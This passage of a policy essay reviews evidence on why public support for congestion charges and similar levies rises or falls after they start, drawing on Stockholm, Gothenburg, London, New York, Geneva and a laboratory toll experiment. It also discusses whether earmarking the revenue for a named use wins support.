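Laboratory experiments allow more control but are less realistic. Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies*, paid 192 students at Colorado State University to play a commuting game in groups of six. In each round, students chose between two routes. Route B always took 12 minutes. Route A took five minutes for one driver and one minute more for each additional driver, so it was faster than Route B even with all six students on it. Each minute of travel cost a student between 2 and 12 tokens, worth six cents each.

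Without a toll, everyone has a reason to take route A, and the group loses 420 tokens a round in travel time. If only the three students with the most valuable time take it, their trips last seven minutes, the others' last 12, and the total loss falls to 339 tokens. A toll of 21 tokens produces this split. A fourth student whose time is worth 4 tokens a minute would save four minutes on route A, worth only 16 tokens, and so does better to stay on route B.

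The students played ten rounds without the toll and ten with it. They voted three times on whether to have it in the last ten rounds: before playing, after the free rounds and after the tolled ones. A die decided which vote counted. In half the groups, the players got back all the toll revenue in equal shares, which left them all better off with the toll. In the other half they got back only 40%, so the group gained overall but students with less valuable time lost.

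| Voting yes to the toll | Before playing | After ten free rounds | After ten tolled rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue returned | 49% | 58% | 80% |
| 40% of revenue returned | 58% | 65% | 50% |
| All students | 54% | 62% | 65% |

The bottom row resembles a mild version of Stockholm but leaves out most of what happened. Between the second and third votes nearly half the students changed their minds, 46 from no to yes and 39 from yes to no, for a net gain of seven yes votes. In the first vote students' choices had little to do with whether they would gain, although they had the numbers to work it out. By the third vote money was the main influence. In the groups that got 40% back, at least 62% of students in each of the three high-value positions voted yes, compared with at most 38% in each of the low-value ones.

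In this experiment, people learned from the trial where their interests lay, and support rose or fell accordingly. A levy that starts out popular, as AI taxes do in polls that name no cost, could therefore lose support during a trial. If most users in a trial of a per-use fee found that they paid it and got nothing back, the laboratory result suggests that many of them would turn against it.

The experiment also suggests that a trial should last long enough for people to adjust, which took the students several rounds. Janusch and colleagues score each group's costs on a scale from 0 (everyone crowds onto route A) to 1 (the lowest possible cost). Groups that got 40% of the revenue back scored 0.03 in the first five tolled rounds and 0.59 in the next five. If the trial had stopped halfway, these students would have seen the toll do almost nothing.

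Every group went through the toll, however, so no group voted three times without one, and part of the change may come from practice at the game. The comparison between full and partial return is sounder, because the two sets of groups differed only in how much money was returned. Janusch and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Cherry and colleagues (2014) also found that a trial run of a corrective tax made people more willing to accept it. Todd Cherry worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. The students also played a 75-minute game, in which they didn't have to change a real commute or decide whether to trust a real mayor.

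After a ruling by Switzerland's Supreme Court, municipalities in the canton of Vaud had to charge residents for rubbish by the bag. *Is Taxing Waste a Waste of Time?* (2018), by Andrea Baranzini, Rafael Lalive and Stefano Carattini, who also worked on the New York study, found that unsorted rubbish fell by about 40% and that residents worried less about whether the charge was fair and effective once they had lived with it. Because a court imposed the charge, existing public support can't explain why these places adopted it. Like drivers under a congestion charge, residents paid directly and could cut their bill by changing a habit, so the case is closer to a fee on chatbot use than to a tax on servers.

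### Charges that never started

Evidence on opinion after a charge starts exists only for charges that did start. Besides Edinburgh and Manchester, Janusch and colleagues list Hong Kong, San Francisco and an earlier plan for Manhattan among the failures. In these places, only the falling half of Goodwin's curve can be observed. Their residents might have come to support the charge, or politicians might have dropped the plans because they sensed that residents would not.

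Charges can also drop out of the record if they are abolished. Suppose ten cities introduce a charge. Support then rises by 20 points in five of them and falls by 20 points in the other five, which abolish the charge within two years. Someone who compares polls from before the start with polls taken five years later will find only the first five cities, each with a gain of 20 points, although the average change across all ten was zero.

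Stockholm's trial is fairly safe from the second problem. Opponents couldn't end the trial early, so the April 2006 survey would have recorded the 19-point rise even if the city had later voted no. Initial support was 34%, so the trial didn't begin because the public was unusually favourable. The study of Vaud's rubbish charge and the student experiments also measured opinion without waiting to see which charges lasted. Gothenburg and Bergen kept their charges even though Gothenburg voted no and opinion in Bergen hardly moved after its new tariff, so popular charges weren't the only ones to last.

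New York's toll nearly failed. Hochul paused it indefinitely and, Trotter writes, lobbied legislators for a replacement tax. If they had passed one, the city would now be counted among the failures, and its only polls would be the unfavourable ones taken before the toll began.

The objection most weakens the advice, often drawn from Stockholm, that governments should introduce an unpopular charge because voters will like it later. Eliasson's surveys are the best support for this advice, but he is uneasy about it and asks whether giving it is ethical. A trial with a real end date and a vote is a partial answer, since people who still oppose the charge can reject it. Gothenburg's charge had no end date and stayed in place after voters rejected it.

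## Visible benefits and rival explanations of the change of mind

Opinion of a charge might improve after it starts for several reasons. People may notice benefits that they had doubted. They may find that paying the charge, or avoiding it, is less trouble than they feared. They may favour whatever arrangement is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. Or they may come to see the charge differently, for example as an ordinary price rather than an attack on motorists.

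Before-and-after polls of overall support look the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers also have to ask people what they pay and what they believe about the charge.

### Stockholm: emptier roads, steady beliefs

Stockholm seems to offer the strongest evidence that visible benefits changed people's minds. Traffic fell at the boundary of the charging zone, and conditions also improved on roads well away from it. In *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) judged that travel times had improved enough for the general public to notice, and called this "pivotal" to the change in attitudes. By 2014 Eliasson, the first author, no longer thought the visible improvement had been pivotal.

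He had no doubts about the benefits themselves. Before the trial, a standard traffic model had forecast that traffic would fall by 16% over the charged hours, and it fell by 20%. The model also predicted that half of the missing car trips would move to public transport and raise passenger numbers by 6%, and passenger numbers rose by 4 to 5%. The reduction in traffic held for years.

Travellers described their own behaviour much less accurately than the model had predicted it. In spring 2006, 24% of car owners said that the charge had made them drive across the boundary less often. Their answers imply that car trips fell by 5 to 10%, but private car trips had fallen by about 30%. Some of the gap may come from vague answers such as "somewhat less", but Eliasson concludes that travellers did not notice about three quarters of the reduction they had made.

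Noticing the benefits doesn't seem to explain why people changed their minds, because belief in those benefits didn't keep pace with support. In the surveys, belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only a little when the trial began, while support rose by 19 points. Between April 2006 and December 2007, support rose another 12 points and belief didn't rise at all. By 2010 and 2011, belief had dropped back to roughly its 2004 level, but support had not changed.

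At any one time, people who believed the charge worked were still much more likely to support it, but that does not show why support rose. Suppose half of a city thinks a charge works, and 80% of those people support it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall support is 50%. If the believers grow to 60% of the city and nothing else changes, support rises to 56%. If it actually rises to 70%, the growth in belief accounts for six of the 20 points, and something else raised support among both believers and sceptics.

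Eliasson did this calculation with 12 groups, which he formed from what people believed and how much the charge affected them. Changes in the sizes of the groups explained only a minor part of the rise. Most of it came from growing support within each group:

| Group in Stockholm | Support at its lowest | Later high point |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the charge had large benefits | 63% | 90% |
| Thought it had some benefits | 35% | 77% |
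| Drivers who often paid it | 15% | 53% |

Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

This is strong evidence against visible benefits as the main cause, but each survey questioned new people. Someone who noticed the emptier streets in 2006, changed her mind, and by 2011 had forgotten what the streets used to be like would appear in the last survey as a supporter who saw no benefit. Eliasson himself thinks that people forget, partly because 20 to 25% of the workforce start or change jobs in a given year and so no longer have the old journey to compare with. The benefits may therefore have changed more minds in 2006 than the later figures suggest. People may also have come to mean something different by "some benefits" as their expectations rose.

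People who like a charge are more willing to believe that it works. *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, published by KTH, the Stockholm university where Eliasson did this research, quotes his colleague Maria Börjesson on a "feedback loop" between support and belief. The Stockholm surveys fit her description, since drivers who expected to pay often were also the most doubtful that the charge would reduce congestion. If support causes some of that belief, the belief explains even less of the change of mind than the calculation suggests.

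That the charge was less trouble than people feared is a better explanation, at least for drivers. Before the trial, Stockholmers expected overcrowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but these problems mostly did not occur. Drivers who gave up trips without noticing can't have missed them much. But support also rose among people without a car, who had no reason to fear the payments. Eliasson accepts that relief at avoiding problems such as overcrowded trains might have won over some of them, but he doubts it could explain such a large and lasting rise in every group.

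### Gothenburg: getting used to it

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed random samples of Gothenburg residents by post in November 2012, two months before the charge began, and again in November 2013. About 40% replied each time (1,582 people, then 1,426). Excluding undecided respondents, support rose from 33% to 50%.

The survey also asked how respondents travelled, how much they paid or expected to pay, what effects they thought the charge would have, and whether they agreed with statements such as "Taxes are too high". With this information the researchers could estimate how much each factor contributed to the rise. Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues (2016), in *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects*, give the results:

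| Possible cause | Share of the rise in support |
|---|---|
| Larger benefits than expected | None (belief in the benefits fell) |
| Smaller drawbacks than expected | At most 9% |
| Better public transport, partly paid for by the charge | 2% |
| Changed views on related matters, such as taxes | 11% |
| A changed understanding of what the charge was | No sign within the year |
| Loss aversion | No sign |
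| Status quo bias | More than two thirds |

Loss aversion, the habit of weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is easy to confuse with status quo bias. Suppose a charge costs a driver €2 and saves her eight minutes, which she values at €1.60. If losses count double for her, she opposes the charge beforehand, because she compares a gain of €1.60 with a loss that feels like €4. A year later, without having learned anything new, she opposes abolishing it, because she would get €2 back but lose eight minutes, a loss that now feels like €3.20. If loss aversion explained the change in Gothenburg, opinion would have moved mainly among people who paid the charge. But it moved by similar amounts in almost every group, including public transport users.

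The researchers inferred status quo bias from what was left over once they had accounted for everything else. If people with the same beliefs, payments and attitudes were more likely to vote yes in 2013 than in 2012, they counted the difference as status quo bias. But that difference would also include the effect of anything the survey didn't ask about, such as a change in the tone of the news or in the kind of person who returns a questionnaire. The even spread of the change across groups makes their reading plausible, but a general change of mood would produce much the same pattern.

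Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached the same conclusion with a different model. The model combines people's attitudes and toll payments into a score, and cut-off points convert the score into an answer between "certainly no" and "certainly yes". From 2012 to 2013, attitudes kept roughly the same influence, but all the cut-offs moved down. The estimated chance that a person with a score of zero leaned towards yes rose from 29% to 43%. However, the study used the same Gothenburg surveys, so it is a second analysis of the same answers.

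The simple idea that people favour whatever exists fits several episodes badly. When Stockholm voted in September 2006, the charge had been off for seven weeks and driving was free again. If the idea were right, support should have drifted back towards the 34% of late 2005, but 53% voted yes. Perhaps seven weeks were too few for people to get used to free driving again. Lyon introduced a charge in 1997 and soon abolished it because the public disliked it, so a charge doesn't always win support by existing for a while.

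Support can also fall again. In Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim, according to Franklin and colleagues, resistance to the tolls grew whenever discussion of their continuation began. *Swedish congestion charges*, a presentation from the International Transport Forum, describes support in Stockholm as unstable because it declined after a later revision of the charge. Gothenburg voted no in September 2014, ten months after the survey had found opinion evenly divided. Franklin and colleagues put much of this down to growing hostility towards Västlänken, a rail tunnel that the charge helped to fund. People seem to get used to a charge when they think the matter is settled, and to become less accepting when somebody reopens it.

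### From moral quarrel to technical detail

Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. Few people have a view on the efficient use of road space, so they judge an unfamiliar charge by their opinion of something familiar that resembles it, such as a tax or an environmental measure. These borrowed opinions are weakly held, so they can change quickly when the comparison changes.

In his account, politicians took no interest in Stockholm's charge while planners presented it as a way to use roads efficiently. It got onto the agenda in the 1990s, when environmentalists adopted it. After the 2002 election, when the Social Democrats broke their promise not to introduce it, the argument became a moral one about honesty, fairness and whether driving was wrong. After the referendum, the centre-right parties that had opposed the charge took it over, and part of the money went to a motorway.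 Drivers could take this as a sign that nobody was condemning them any more. By 2012 the parties were discussing prices and charging points.

Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for the 9-point fall in support before anyone had paid anything. Support fell most among people who wouldn't have to pay, but a broken promise or hostile talk about motorists could easily have put them off.

The evidence that people came to see the charge differently is mostly indirect. The surveys had no question about what people thought the charge resembled, and Eliasson calls parts of his account speculative. The Gothenburg researchers could test one consequence. If people had stopped seeing the charge as a tax and begun to see it as an environmental measure, their views on taxes should have predicted their vote less well than before, and their views on the environment should have predicted it better.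 Neither happened, though a single year may be too short for such a change to show, since the dispute in Stockholm took about four years to die down.

### New York: asking before and after

New York's toll made it possible to test these explanations outside Scandinavia. For her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, Yang (2025) surveyed residents of the New York metropolitan area through the polling company YouGov in May 2024, and residents of both the metropolitan area and upstate counties in October 2024 and February 2025. Some respondents took part more than once, so she could check that individuals had changed their minds.

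The traffic benefits were real but modest. Yang collected driving times from a mapping service and compared routes into the toll zone with routes outside the city. After the toll began, driving times into the zone fell by about 10% at noon and slightly more at 5 p.m. The change at 8 a.m. was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because commuters have to arrive at a fixed time. Car commuters saved about three minutes on average. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimated that speeds inside the zone rose by 11%, using other places to estimate what speeds would have been without the toll.

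| Yang's surveys | Before the toll | One month after |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 38% | 41% |
| Oppose | 41% | 33% |
| Definitely oppose | 29% | 22% |
| Had heard nothing about the toll | 22% | 10% |
| Named the right price | 35% | 53% |
| Saw no effect on their own travel times (metropolitan area) | 64% | 81% |
| Thought travel times in the city had improved or would improve (metropolitan area) | 38% | 42% |

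Opposition fell by more than support rose, so the group in the middle grew, much as it had in Stockholm. The rise in support was much smaller than the ten-point rise between December and May that Streetsblog NYC reported from Siena's polls. But those polls were worded differently, and Yang's last survey came only a month after the charge began.

Some of the change in Yang's surveys may have nothing to do with experience of the toll. In October the planned toll for a car was $15, and by February it was $9. A driver who opposed a $15 toll but accepted a $9 one would count as having changed his mind, even if he would have accepted $9 all along. Donald Trump had also won the presidency in between and ordered an end to the toll. Yang had no comparison group that went through the same months without a toll, so she can't separate these influences from the effect of living with it.

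New Yorkers, like Stockholmers, predicted their own behaviour badly, but in the opposite direction. Before the toll, 20% expected to commute by car once it began, but 33% did, and respondents took the subway far less than they had expected. The lower price must explain part of the difference. Yang tried to allow for the lower price with a model of how people trade off money and time. Respondents' actual choices, both before and after the toll began, implied that they valued an hour at about $17. Their predictions implied about $12, as if they expected to mind the toll more than they did. But the estimates are so imprecise that the gap between the two values could be due to chance.

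In the metropolitan area, 16% had expected longer commutes, but only 4% reported them afterwards. This suggests that the toll disrupted people less than they had feared. Support rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, and among richer and poorer households, but car commuters were more likely than others to turn against the toll. In Stockholm, even drivers who often paid were mostly in favour by 2011, but New York's car commuters had experienced the toll for only one month, and saving three minutes a trip may not have seemed much for $9.

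Yang then tested directly whether people who saved time became supporters. Respondents whose commute had become faster according to the mapping data were about 11 points more likely than others to say that it had improved, so they had noticed. But their support for the toll was an estimated one point lower, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way because she had only 771 answers. This rules out a very large effect of personal gain, but not a moderate one.

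### Two routes and a change of mind

Yang suspected that people cared more about whether the toll worked for the city than about their own journeys, and she tested this with an experiment in the February survey. She asked respondents to guess the driving time on two routes after the toll began. One route ran from New Jersey to Midtown Manhattan, inside the toll zone, and had taken 18 minutes before the toll. The other stayed outside the zone and had taken 30. She also asked whether they supported the toll.

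She then told a random third of the respondents that the Manhattan route now took 13 minutes. She told another third that the outside route now took 34 minutes, since some drivers go round to avoid the toll. She gave the rest no information, then asked everyone about their support again.

| Fact shown | Already in favour: still in favour afterwards | Opposed or neutral: in favour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
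| None | 91% | 7% |
| Manhattan route five minutes faster | 90% | 16% |
| Outside route four minutes slower | 77% | 3% |

News of the faster route raised support by 9 points among people who had not been in favour, and news of the slower route cut it by 14 points among people who had. (The fall from 7% to 3% could be chance.) The effects were largest among those whose guesses had been too pessimistic about the Manhattan route or too optimistic about the outside one, which suggests that people were learning something. Republicans and car users reacted like everyone else. Only 21 respondents could plausibly have used either route to get to work, so hardly anyone was responding to news about their own commute.

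The experiment is good evidence that facts about whether a charge works can raise or lower support for it, so a city that publishes its measurements risks losing support. But Yang asked again within the same survey, so the effect may not have lasted, and some respondents may have guessed which answer was expected.

Yang goes a step further in concluding that people changed their minds over the winter for the same reason. The share who thought the toll improved travel times in the city rose by only four points, from 38% to 42%. To explain even the three-point rise in support, nearly every newly convinced person would have had to switch. Status quo bias would also produce the similar shift across most groups in New York, and Yang's surveys don't test for it in the way the Gothenburg study did. Her results and Eliasson's can both be right, since facts about effectiveness can move people who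 hear them, while most people never hear them or don't connect them with anything they see.

### Underrating what other drivers will do

If people do misjudge a charge in advance, it may be because they see the policy's direct effect but underestimate how other people will adapt to it. Yang takes this theory from work by Dal Bó and colleagues. Drivers can easily foresee paying the toll, but may overlook the shorter queues that result when many other people change their travel.

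This could lead a driver who would gain from a toll to vote against it. On the road in the first section, a €2 toll removed 500 of the 1,000 cars and cut the drive from 30 minutes to 20. Suppose one driver values her time at 40 cents a minute, twice as much as everyone else. The toll saves her ten minutes, worth €4, so she gains €2 per trip. If she expects only 200 cars to leave the road, she predicts a saving of four minutes, worth €1.60, and votes against the toll to avoid losing 40 cents.

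Dal Bó and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Participants could choose a version with a penalty for cheating. The penalty lowered the listed payoffs but made cooperation likely enough that players could expect to earn more. Participants still consistently preferred the original game.

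Yang looked for the same kind of mistake in London. She combined a survey of 1,548 residents from 2000, three years before the charge, with census data on how people commuted to estimate how much each area would gain once drivers had adapted. About 60% of commuters stood to gain, but support before the charge began was below 40%. Surprisingly, areas that stood to gain more were less in favour, and a 1% larger expected gain was associated with 4.5% less support.

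Underrating other people's reactions can explain why winners oppose a charge, but not why losers support one. Yang therefore proposes a broader mistake, egocentric bias, in which people assume that others will react as they do. Drivers who would pay and keep driving expect the queues to remain, while drivers who would switch to the bus expect more relief than actually comes. Support also matched self-interest more closely where more voters had degrees, as one would expect if the mismatch came from mistaken forecasts.

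The London result depends on a long chain of estimates. The survey didn't record where people worked, which largely determines whether they would pay, and it asked about a permit to drive into central London when no detailed plan existed. The areas with the most to gain probably had many well-paid drivers, who may have disliked the idea, or the left-wing mayor behind it, for other reasons. Yang controls for some such differences but says she can't isolate the exact source of the mistaken beliefs.

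The evidence from London fits the visible-benefits explanation better than the evidence from Stockholm or Gothenburg does. After the charge began, average speed in the centre rose from 8.3 to 10.7 miles an hour. The share of Londoners who thought the charge was effective at reducing traffic rose from about half to more than 70%, and support rose with it, from about 40% to nearly 60% within a month or two. Between London and New York, the city with the larger traffic effect also had the larger change of opinion. Gothenburg doesn't fit this pattern, because support there rose by 17 points even though the city had little congestion to relieve.

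### A larger study without results so far

The New York study by Carattini and colleagues should be able to settle some of this. They planned to survey 12,000 people in December 2024 and again in June 2025: 4,000 in the New York area, 4,500 in the four American comparison areas, 2,000 in London and 1,500 in Singapore.

In the first round, a random half of participants read that traffic fell by 20 to 30% in London, Milan, Singapore and Stockholm, that air quality improved and accidents fell, and that congestion costs New York an estimated $20 billion a year. The other half read only a one-sentence definition. This produces four groups of people, who have the information, experience of the toll, both or neither. If reading about a charge has the same effect as living with one, an informed resident of Philadelphia in December should think much like an uninformed New Yorker in June. If information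 helps people to make sense of what they see, New Yorkers who read the text should have changed their views more than those who didn't.

The researchers expected about half of the respondents to drop out between rounds and planned to replace them with new ones. The new respondents also serve as a check, because people who have already answered once may guess what the researchers are looking for. The design still can't separate status quo bias from every other cause, but it follows the same people through six months of the toll and compares them with people elsewhere. Neither Gothenburg's surveys nor Yang's did both. The study's public registration, Carattini's *Beliefs and Information in Gotham* (2024), lists no papers or data, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

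### What another charge would need

Until then, the evidence favours status quo bias as the largest single cause in Gothenburg and probably in Stockholm. Visible benefits seem to have mattered more in London, and lower-than-feared costs played some part everywhere. For the same shift to happen with another charge, each explanation requires something different:

- Visible benefits can win people over only if the effect is large, arrives soon and clearly comes from the charge. Yang points out that congestion pricing is unusual here, since most taxes have no effect that voters can see within weeks. Someone also has to measure the effect and publish it, and the news has to be good. If the hidden benefit is that other people change their behaviour, a charge that leaves behaviour alone has no such benefit to reveal.
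- A cost that turns out smaller than people feared can help only if they overestimated it to begin with, and people who expect somebody else to pay have not.
- Status quo bias asks the least of the charge, which needn't even work. But a government has to start it without waiting for a majority, and it has to last long enough to seem settled. People also have to know that it exists, which is unlikely with a tax like Virginia's.
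- A change in how people see the charge needs an earlier quarrel that can die down, and usually an event that ends it, such as a vote that the losing side accepts. A charge that starts out popular because it sounds like making rich companies pay has no such quarrel behind it, and it might lose supporters if they began to think of it as a tax on something they use every day.

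## Earmarked revenue

Voters who decide on a charge before it starts haven't had time to get used to it, but the government can still tell them how it will spend the money. Earmarking binds the revenue of a charge to a named use, such as buses. Revenue from a general tax instead goes into a common budget that politicians divide up each year, while a rebate returns the money to people as a payment or a cut in another tax. An earmark is also a rule that others can enforce, whereas a mayor who only promises to spend the money on buses can change her mind.

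London reserves its road-charging revenue for transport. According to *Impacts Monitoring* (2007), a report by the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), the government's plans for a London mayor included the power to keep this revenue for transport in the city. The law at first protected only revenue from charges that began within ten years of London getting its new government, and only for an initial period. Parliament removed both limits in the *Local Transport Act 2008*. The rule is still loose, because TfL can spend the revenue left after running costs on anything that directly or indirectly serves the mayor's own transport strategy.

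Even a strict earmarking rule may not increase spending on the earmarked purpose. Suppose a city spends £500 million a year on transport out of general taxes, and a new charge raises £100 million that must also go to transport. If the city keeps its own spending at £500 million, transport gets £600 million. If it cuts its own spending to £400 million, transport still gets £500 million. All the revenue from the charge has gone to transport, but the city has £100 million more to spend on other things.

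### Why a named use might win support

One possible reason earmarking raises support is that it adds a benefit. In the first section's example, a driver who pays €2 to save ten minutes is no better off until the city spends her money on something she values. If that benefit is what matters to people, they should prefer the use of the revenue that helps them most, and they should like a rebate about as much as a service of the same worth.

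Earmarking may also show people that the charge is meant to do more than raise money. Many people doubt that a charge will change what people do. *Green Taxes in a Post-Paris World* (Carattini, Baranzini and colleagues, 2017) describes focus groups in which participants suspected that environmental taxes were an excuse to raise revenue, and wondered how such a tax could help the environment if the government handed the money back. Spending the money on the problem answers that worry. If this explanation is right, the demand for earmarking should fade once people believe that the charge works by itself.

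People may want revenue earmarked to limit a government they distrust. If so, a law should persuade more people than a promise, and buses already on the street should persuade more people than a law.

On average, road charges are more popular when their revenue is earmarked. Baranzini, Carattini and Tesauro (2021), in *Designing Effective and Acceptable Road Pricing Schemes*, cite a review in which support averaged 55% across 19 schemes that devoted the revenue to environmental purposes and 35% across 32 that did not. But the schemes probably also differed in price, place and other ways, so the whole 20-point gap can't be attributed to earmarking.

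### London: buses before the charge

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, reviewed the charge after about ten months. It cited a pre-launch survey in which support rose from 30% to 58% when people heard that all the revenue would improve public transport. The increase is large, but the question presented this use of the money as fact, so respondents didn't have to decide whether they believed it.

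Londoners soon saw bus services improve. Two days before the charge started, *Bus boost before charge starts* (BBC News, 2003) reported that extra buses were arriving on eight routes, as part of a plan for 11,000 more places at rush hour. The charge had not yet raised any money, so other funds must have paid for them. About 85% of the people entering central London in the morning peak already used public transport, so they got a better service without paying the charge. Within months, waiting times had fallen by a third on bus routes serving the zone and the road around it, partly because the charge had reduced traffic and buses could move faster.

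Estimates of the London charge's yearly surplus fell from £200 million in 2001 to £121 million just before the launch and £68 million by November 2003. The charge deterred more drivers than TfL had expected, and evasion and fewer commercial vehicles in the fleet scheme also reduced revenue. To balance its budget, TfL postponed road improvements, delayed the purchase of rail carriages and cut spending on road safety campaigns. A business group, London First, told the Assembly that people were unsure where the money was going. The government had also indicated that it would cut its transport grant to London by £200 million in 2005/06, and business and motoring groups suspected that the charge was the reason. If they were right, London had the problem described in the £500 million example.

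Londoners' support for the charge rose within a month or two of its launch, before TfL revised its budget in July. The charge's revenue had paid for very little when opinion changed, so it can't have won them over. The new buses may have helped, but they arrived at the same time as the faster traffic, and the polls can't separate the two effects.

### New York: a law and a long wait

New York also put its commitment into law, but drivers have had to wait longer for results. The state's 2019 budget required the toll to support $15 billion of projects by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway. According to *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), a set of Transportation Research Board webinar slides, the toll raised $578 million in 2025. At that rate it would take 26 years to collect $15 billion, so the authority can build sooner only by borrowing against future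 tolls.

*In Tolls We Trust*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, blames this delay for the toll's weak support. It argues that Londoners could ride better buses at once, whereas New Yorkers see their money disappear into a capital budget. The timing did differ, but the difference in opinion is less clear. Siena's polls in New York City recorded a rise in support close to London's within two months, when the toll had hardly had time to build anything, though a change in the polls' wording probably accounts for some of the rise.

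The wait also gives politicians time to reconsider. In October 2026 Governor Hochul's office announced the start of a Bryant Park subway station upgrade "funded by congestion pricing". Meyer (2026) reports in *Friday's Headlines* that she told a radio station the same day that she was "taking a look at" calling off the rise to $12 planned for 2028. New York's law specifies how the revenue must be used, but the governor can still influence how much the charge raises.

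The earmark may have mattered more to organisations than to voters. Charles Komanoff, an analyst and long-time supporter of the toll who spoke at the TRB webinar, credits New York's transit advocates with overwhelming the opposition. Their coalition included riders' groups and environmentalists, but also the real estate lobby and Uber. Riders' groups would have had less reason to fight for a toll that fed the general budget. When Hochul paused the toll in 2024 and looked for a replacement tax, the $15 billion of projects still needed funding.

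### Gothenburg and Manchester: packages that lost

In Gothenburg, earmarking was more effective at persuading politicians than the public. A party that wanted to abolish the charge would have had to explain what it would do about the national transport grants tied to it. Voters did not face that problem in the same way, and 56% of them voted against the charge.

Part of the money was meant for Västlänken, the unpopular rail tunnel. Naming a use gives people who dislike it a reason to oppose the charge, even if they don't mind paying. Smaller and more familiar projects seem safer. A study that Frondel and colleagues cite suggests that support for a charge in Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands, could grow if the city spent the money on parks or better buses rather than a new rapid transit line.

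Greater Manchester offered new tram lines and buses together with its charge, but only 21% of voters supported the package. The 28-point gain suggested by the survey before London's charge can't have carried over in full to this vote, because it exceeds the package's total support. The package may still have won some votes that the charge alone would have lost.

Baranzini and colleagues report that the public found the two-boundary charges in Manchester and Edinburgh too complicated. In an Edinburgh survey, only 48% of respondents knew how much they would have to pay, and 37% believed the charge could reduce congestion. Research on Edinburgh also found that spending on public transport doesn't win people over if they expect no real improvement in their daily lives. That may well have been a problem in Manchester too, since nobody could ride the new trams before voting.

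### Geneva: what people choose when they can compare

Cities offer voters one package at a time, so it is hard to tell which part they liked. Baranzini and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2017 by surveying 1,414 people in Geneva and nearby parts of Switzerland and France. Each person voted in ten imaginary ballots, choosing one of two different congestion charges or no charge.

The researchers varied the price (from 0.20 to 5 Swiss francs per crossing), the area, the way the price changed, the size of any exemption, who received it, and the use of the revenue. They combined these features at random, which let them estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a design. The table shows the effect of each use of revenue, in percentage points, compared with cutting the annual vehicle registration fee.

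| Use of the revenue | Everyone | People in the canton of Geneva | People outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | +8.2 | +8.4 | +8.0 |
| Reducing pollution | +5.1 | +6.2 | +3.9 |
| Roads and other transport infrastructure | +5.0 | +5.6 | +4.4 |
| A tunnel or bridge across the lake | +3.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |

Personal benefit explains some of this. People outside the canton liked the lake crossing about twice as much as Genevans did, and many of them could use it to avoid the city centre. But personal benefit doesn't explain why the cut in the registration fee came last in every group, including Genevans, who would have received it. This fits the idea that people want the money to serve the same purpose as the charge.

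The researchers left a general tax out of the experiment because earlier studies had found it politically hopeless and the Swiss government's rules for pilot schemes excluded it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that voters prefer earmarking to a general tax. The rebate it did include benefited only vehicle owners, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would react to an equal payment for everyone.

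Price mattered more than the use of the revenue. Baranzini and colleagues found that raising the charge from 1 franc to 2 made people almost nine points less likely to choose it, slightly more than the gain from spending the money on public transport. At 5 francs, the loss compared with no charge was 33 points. These figures describe choices among three options, so they don't directly predict shares of a yes-or-no vote, but they suggest that a good earmark can offset only a small price increase.

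Fully exempting some group also raised support by about seven points compared with exempting no one. People preferred to exempt residents of the charged area, mostly because the residents themselves did. Exempting delivery vehicles was more popular than exempting electric cars. A resident's car delays other drivers as much as anyone else's, and each exemption leaves less revenue for the buses that were supposed to win support.

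A surcharge of 0.20 francs per kilometre driven inside the zone also lowered support by 4.5 points, perhaps because the bill would be hard to predict or because the system would track people's movements. Extra charges at peak hours had no clear effect. These voters seemed to prefer a price they could remember to one based on the delay each driver causes, which economists favour.

About 23% of respondents accepted a charge in all ten ballots, and about as many rejected it in all ten. The rest accepted or rejected it depending on the design. The most popular design won 65% support, but it charged 0.20 francs, only at peak hours and only for entering a small area. Residents were exempt, and the revenue went to public transport. A charge that small would probably keep few cars off the road.

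The study also tested whether information affected support. A random third of respondents read that charges had cut pollution and noise in other cities, and their support averaged 57%, compared with 51% among those who read nothing extra. Support was 53% among those who read about reduced congestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Switzerland: do people want the earmark or the effect?

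On 8 March 2015, 92% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to replace value-added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy. Carattini and colleagues used a survey of about 1,500 people, taken after the ballot, to ask how they would have liked the state to use the revenue from an energy tax. About 57% chose subsidies for energy efficiency and renewable energy, 19% wanted to return the money to households and firms, 13% wanted to cut other taxes, as the plan had proposed, and 11% wanted to help people on low incomes.

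The researchers conclude that the plan would have done much better if it had earmarked the revenue for the environment, though it would still have been far from passing. They estimate that replacing value-added tax would have required a tax of at least 300 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with 60 francs under Switzerland's existing tax on heating fuels. Opponents spoke of petrol prices tripling. Earlier Swiss votes are also mixed evidence for earmarking. In 2000, a package that earmarked energy tax revenue won 46.6% of the vote, barely more than the 44.6% for a plan that returned it, and a proposal to spend half the money on solar energy won only 31.9%.

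A second survey at about the same time had a different result. Around 1,200 people chose between carbon taxes of 60 to 150 francs per tonne with different uses for the money. For each tax, they saw a model's estimates of the cut in emissions and the cost to an average household and a poor one. Environmental spending was no more popular than a cut in income tax. Help for low-income households and an equal payment to everyone were each about 14 points more popular than the tax cut.

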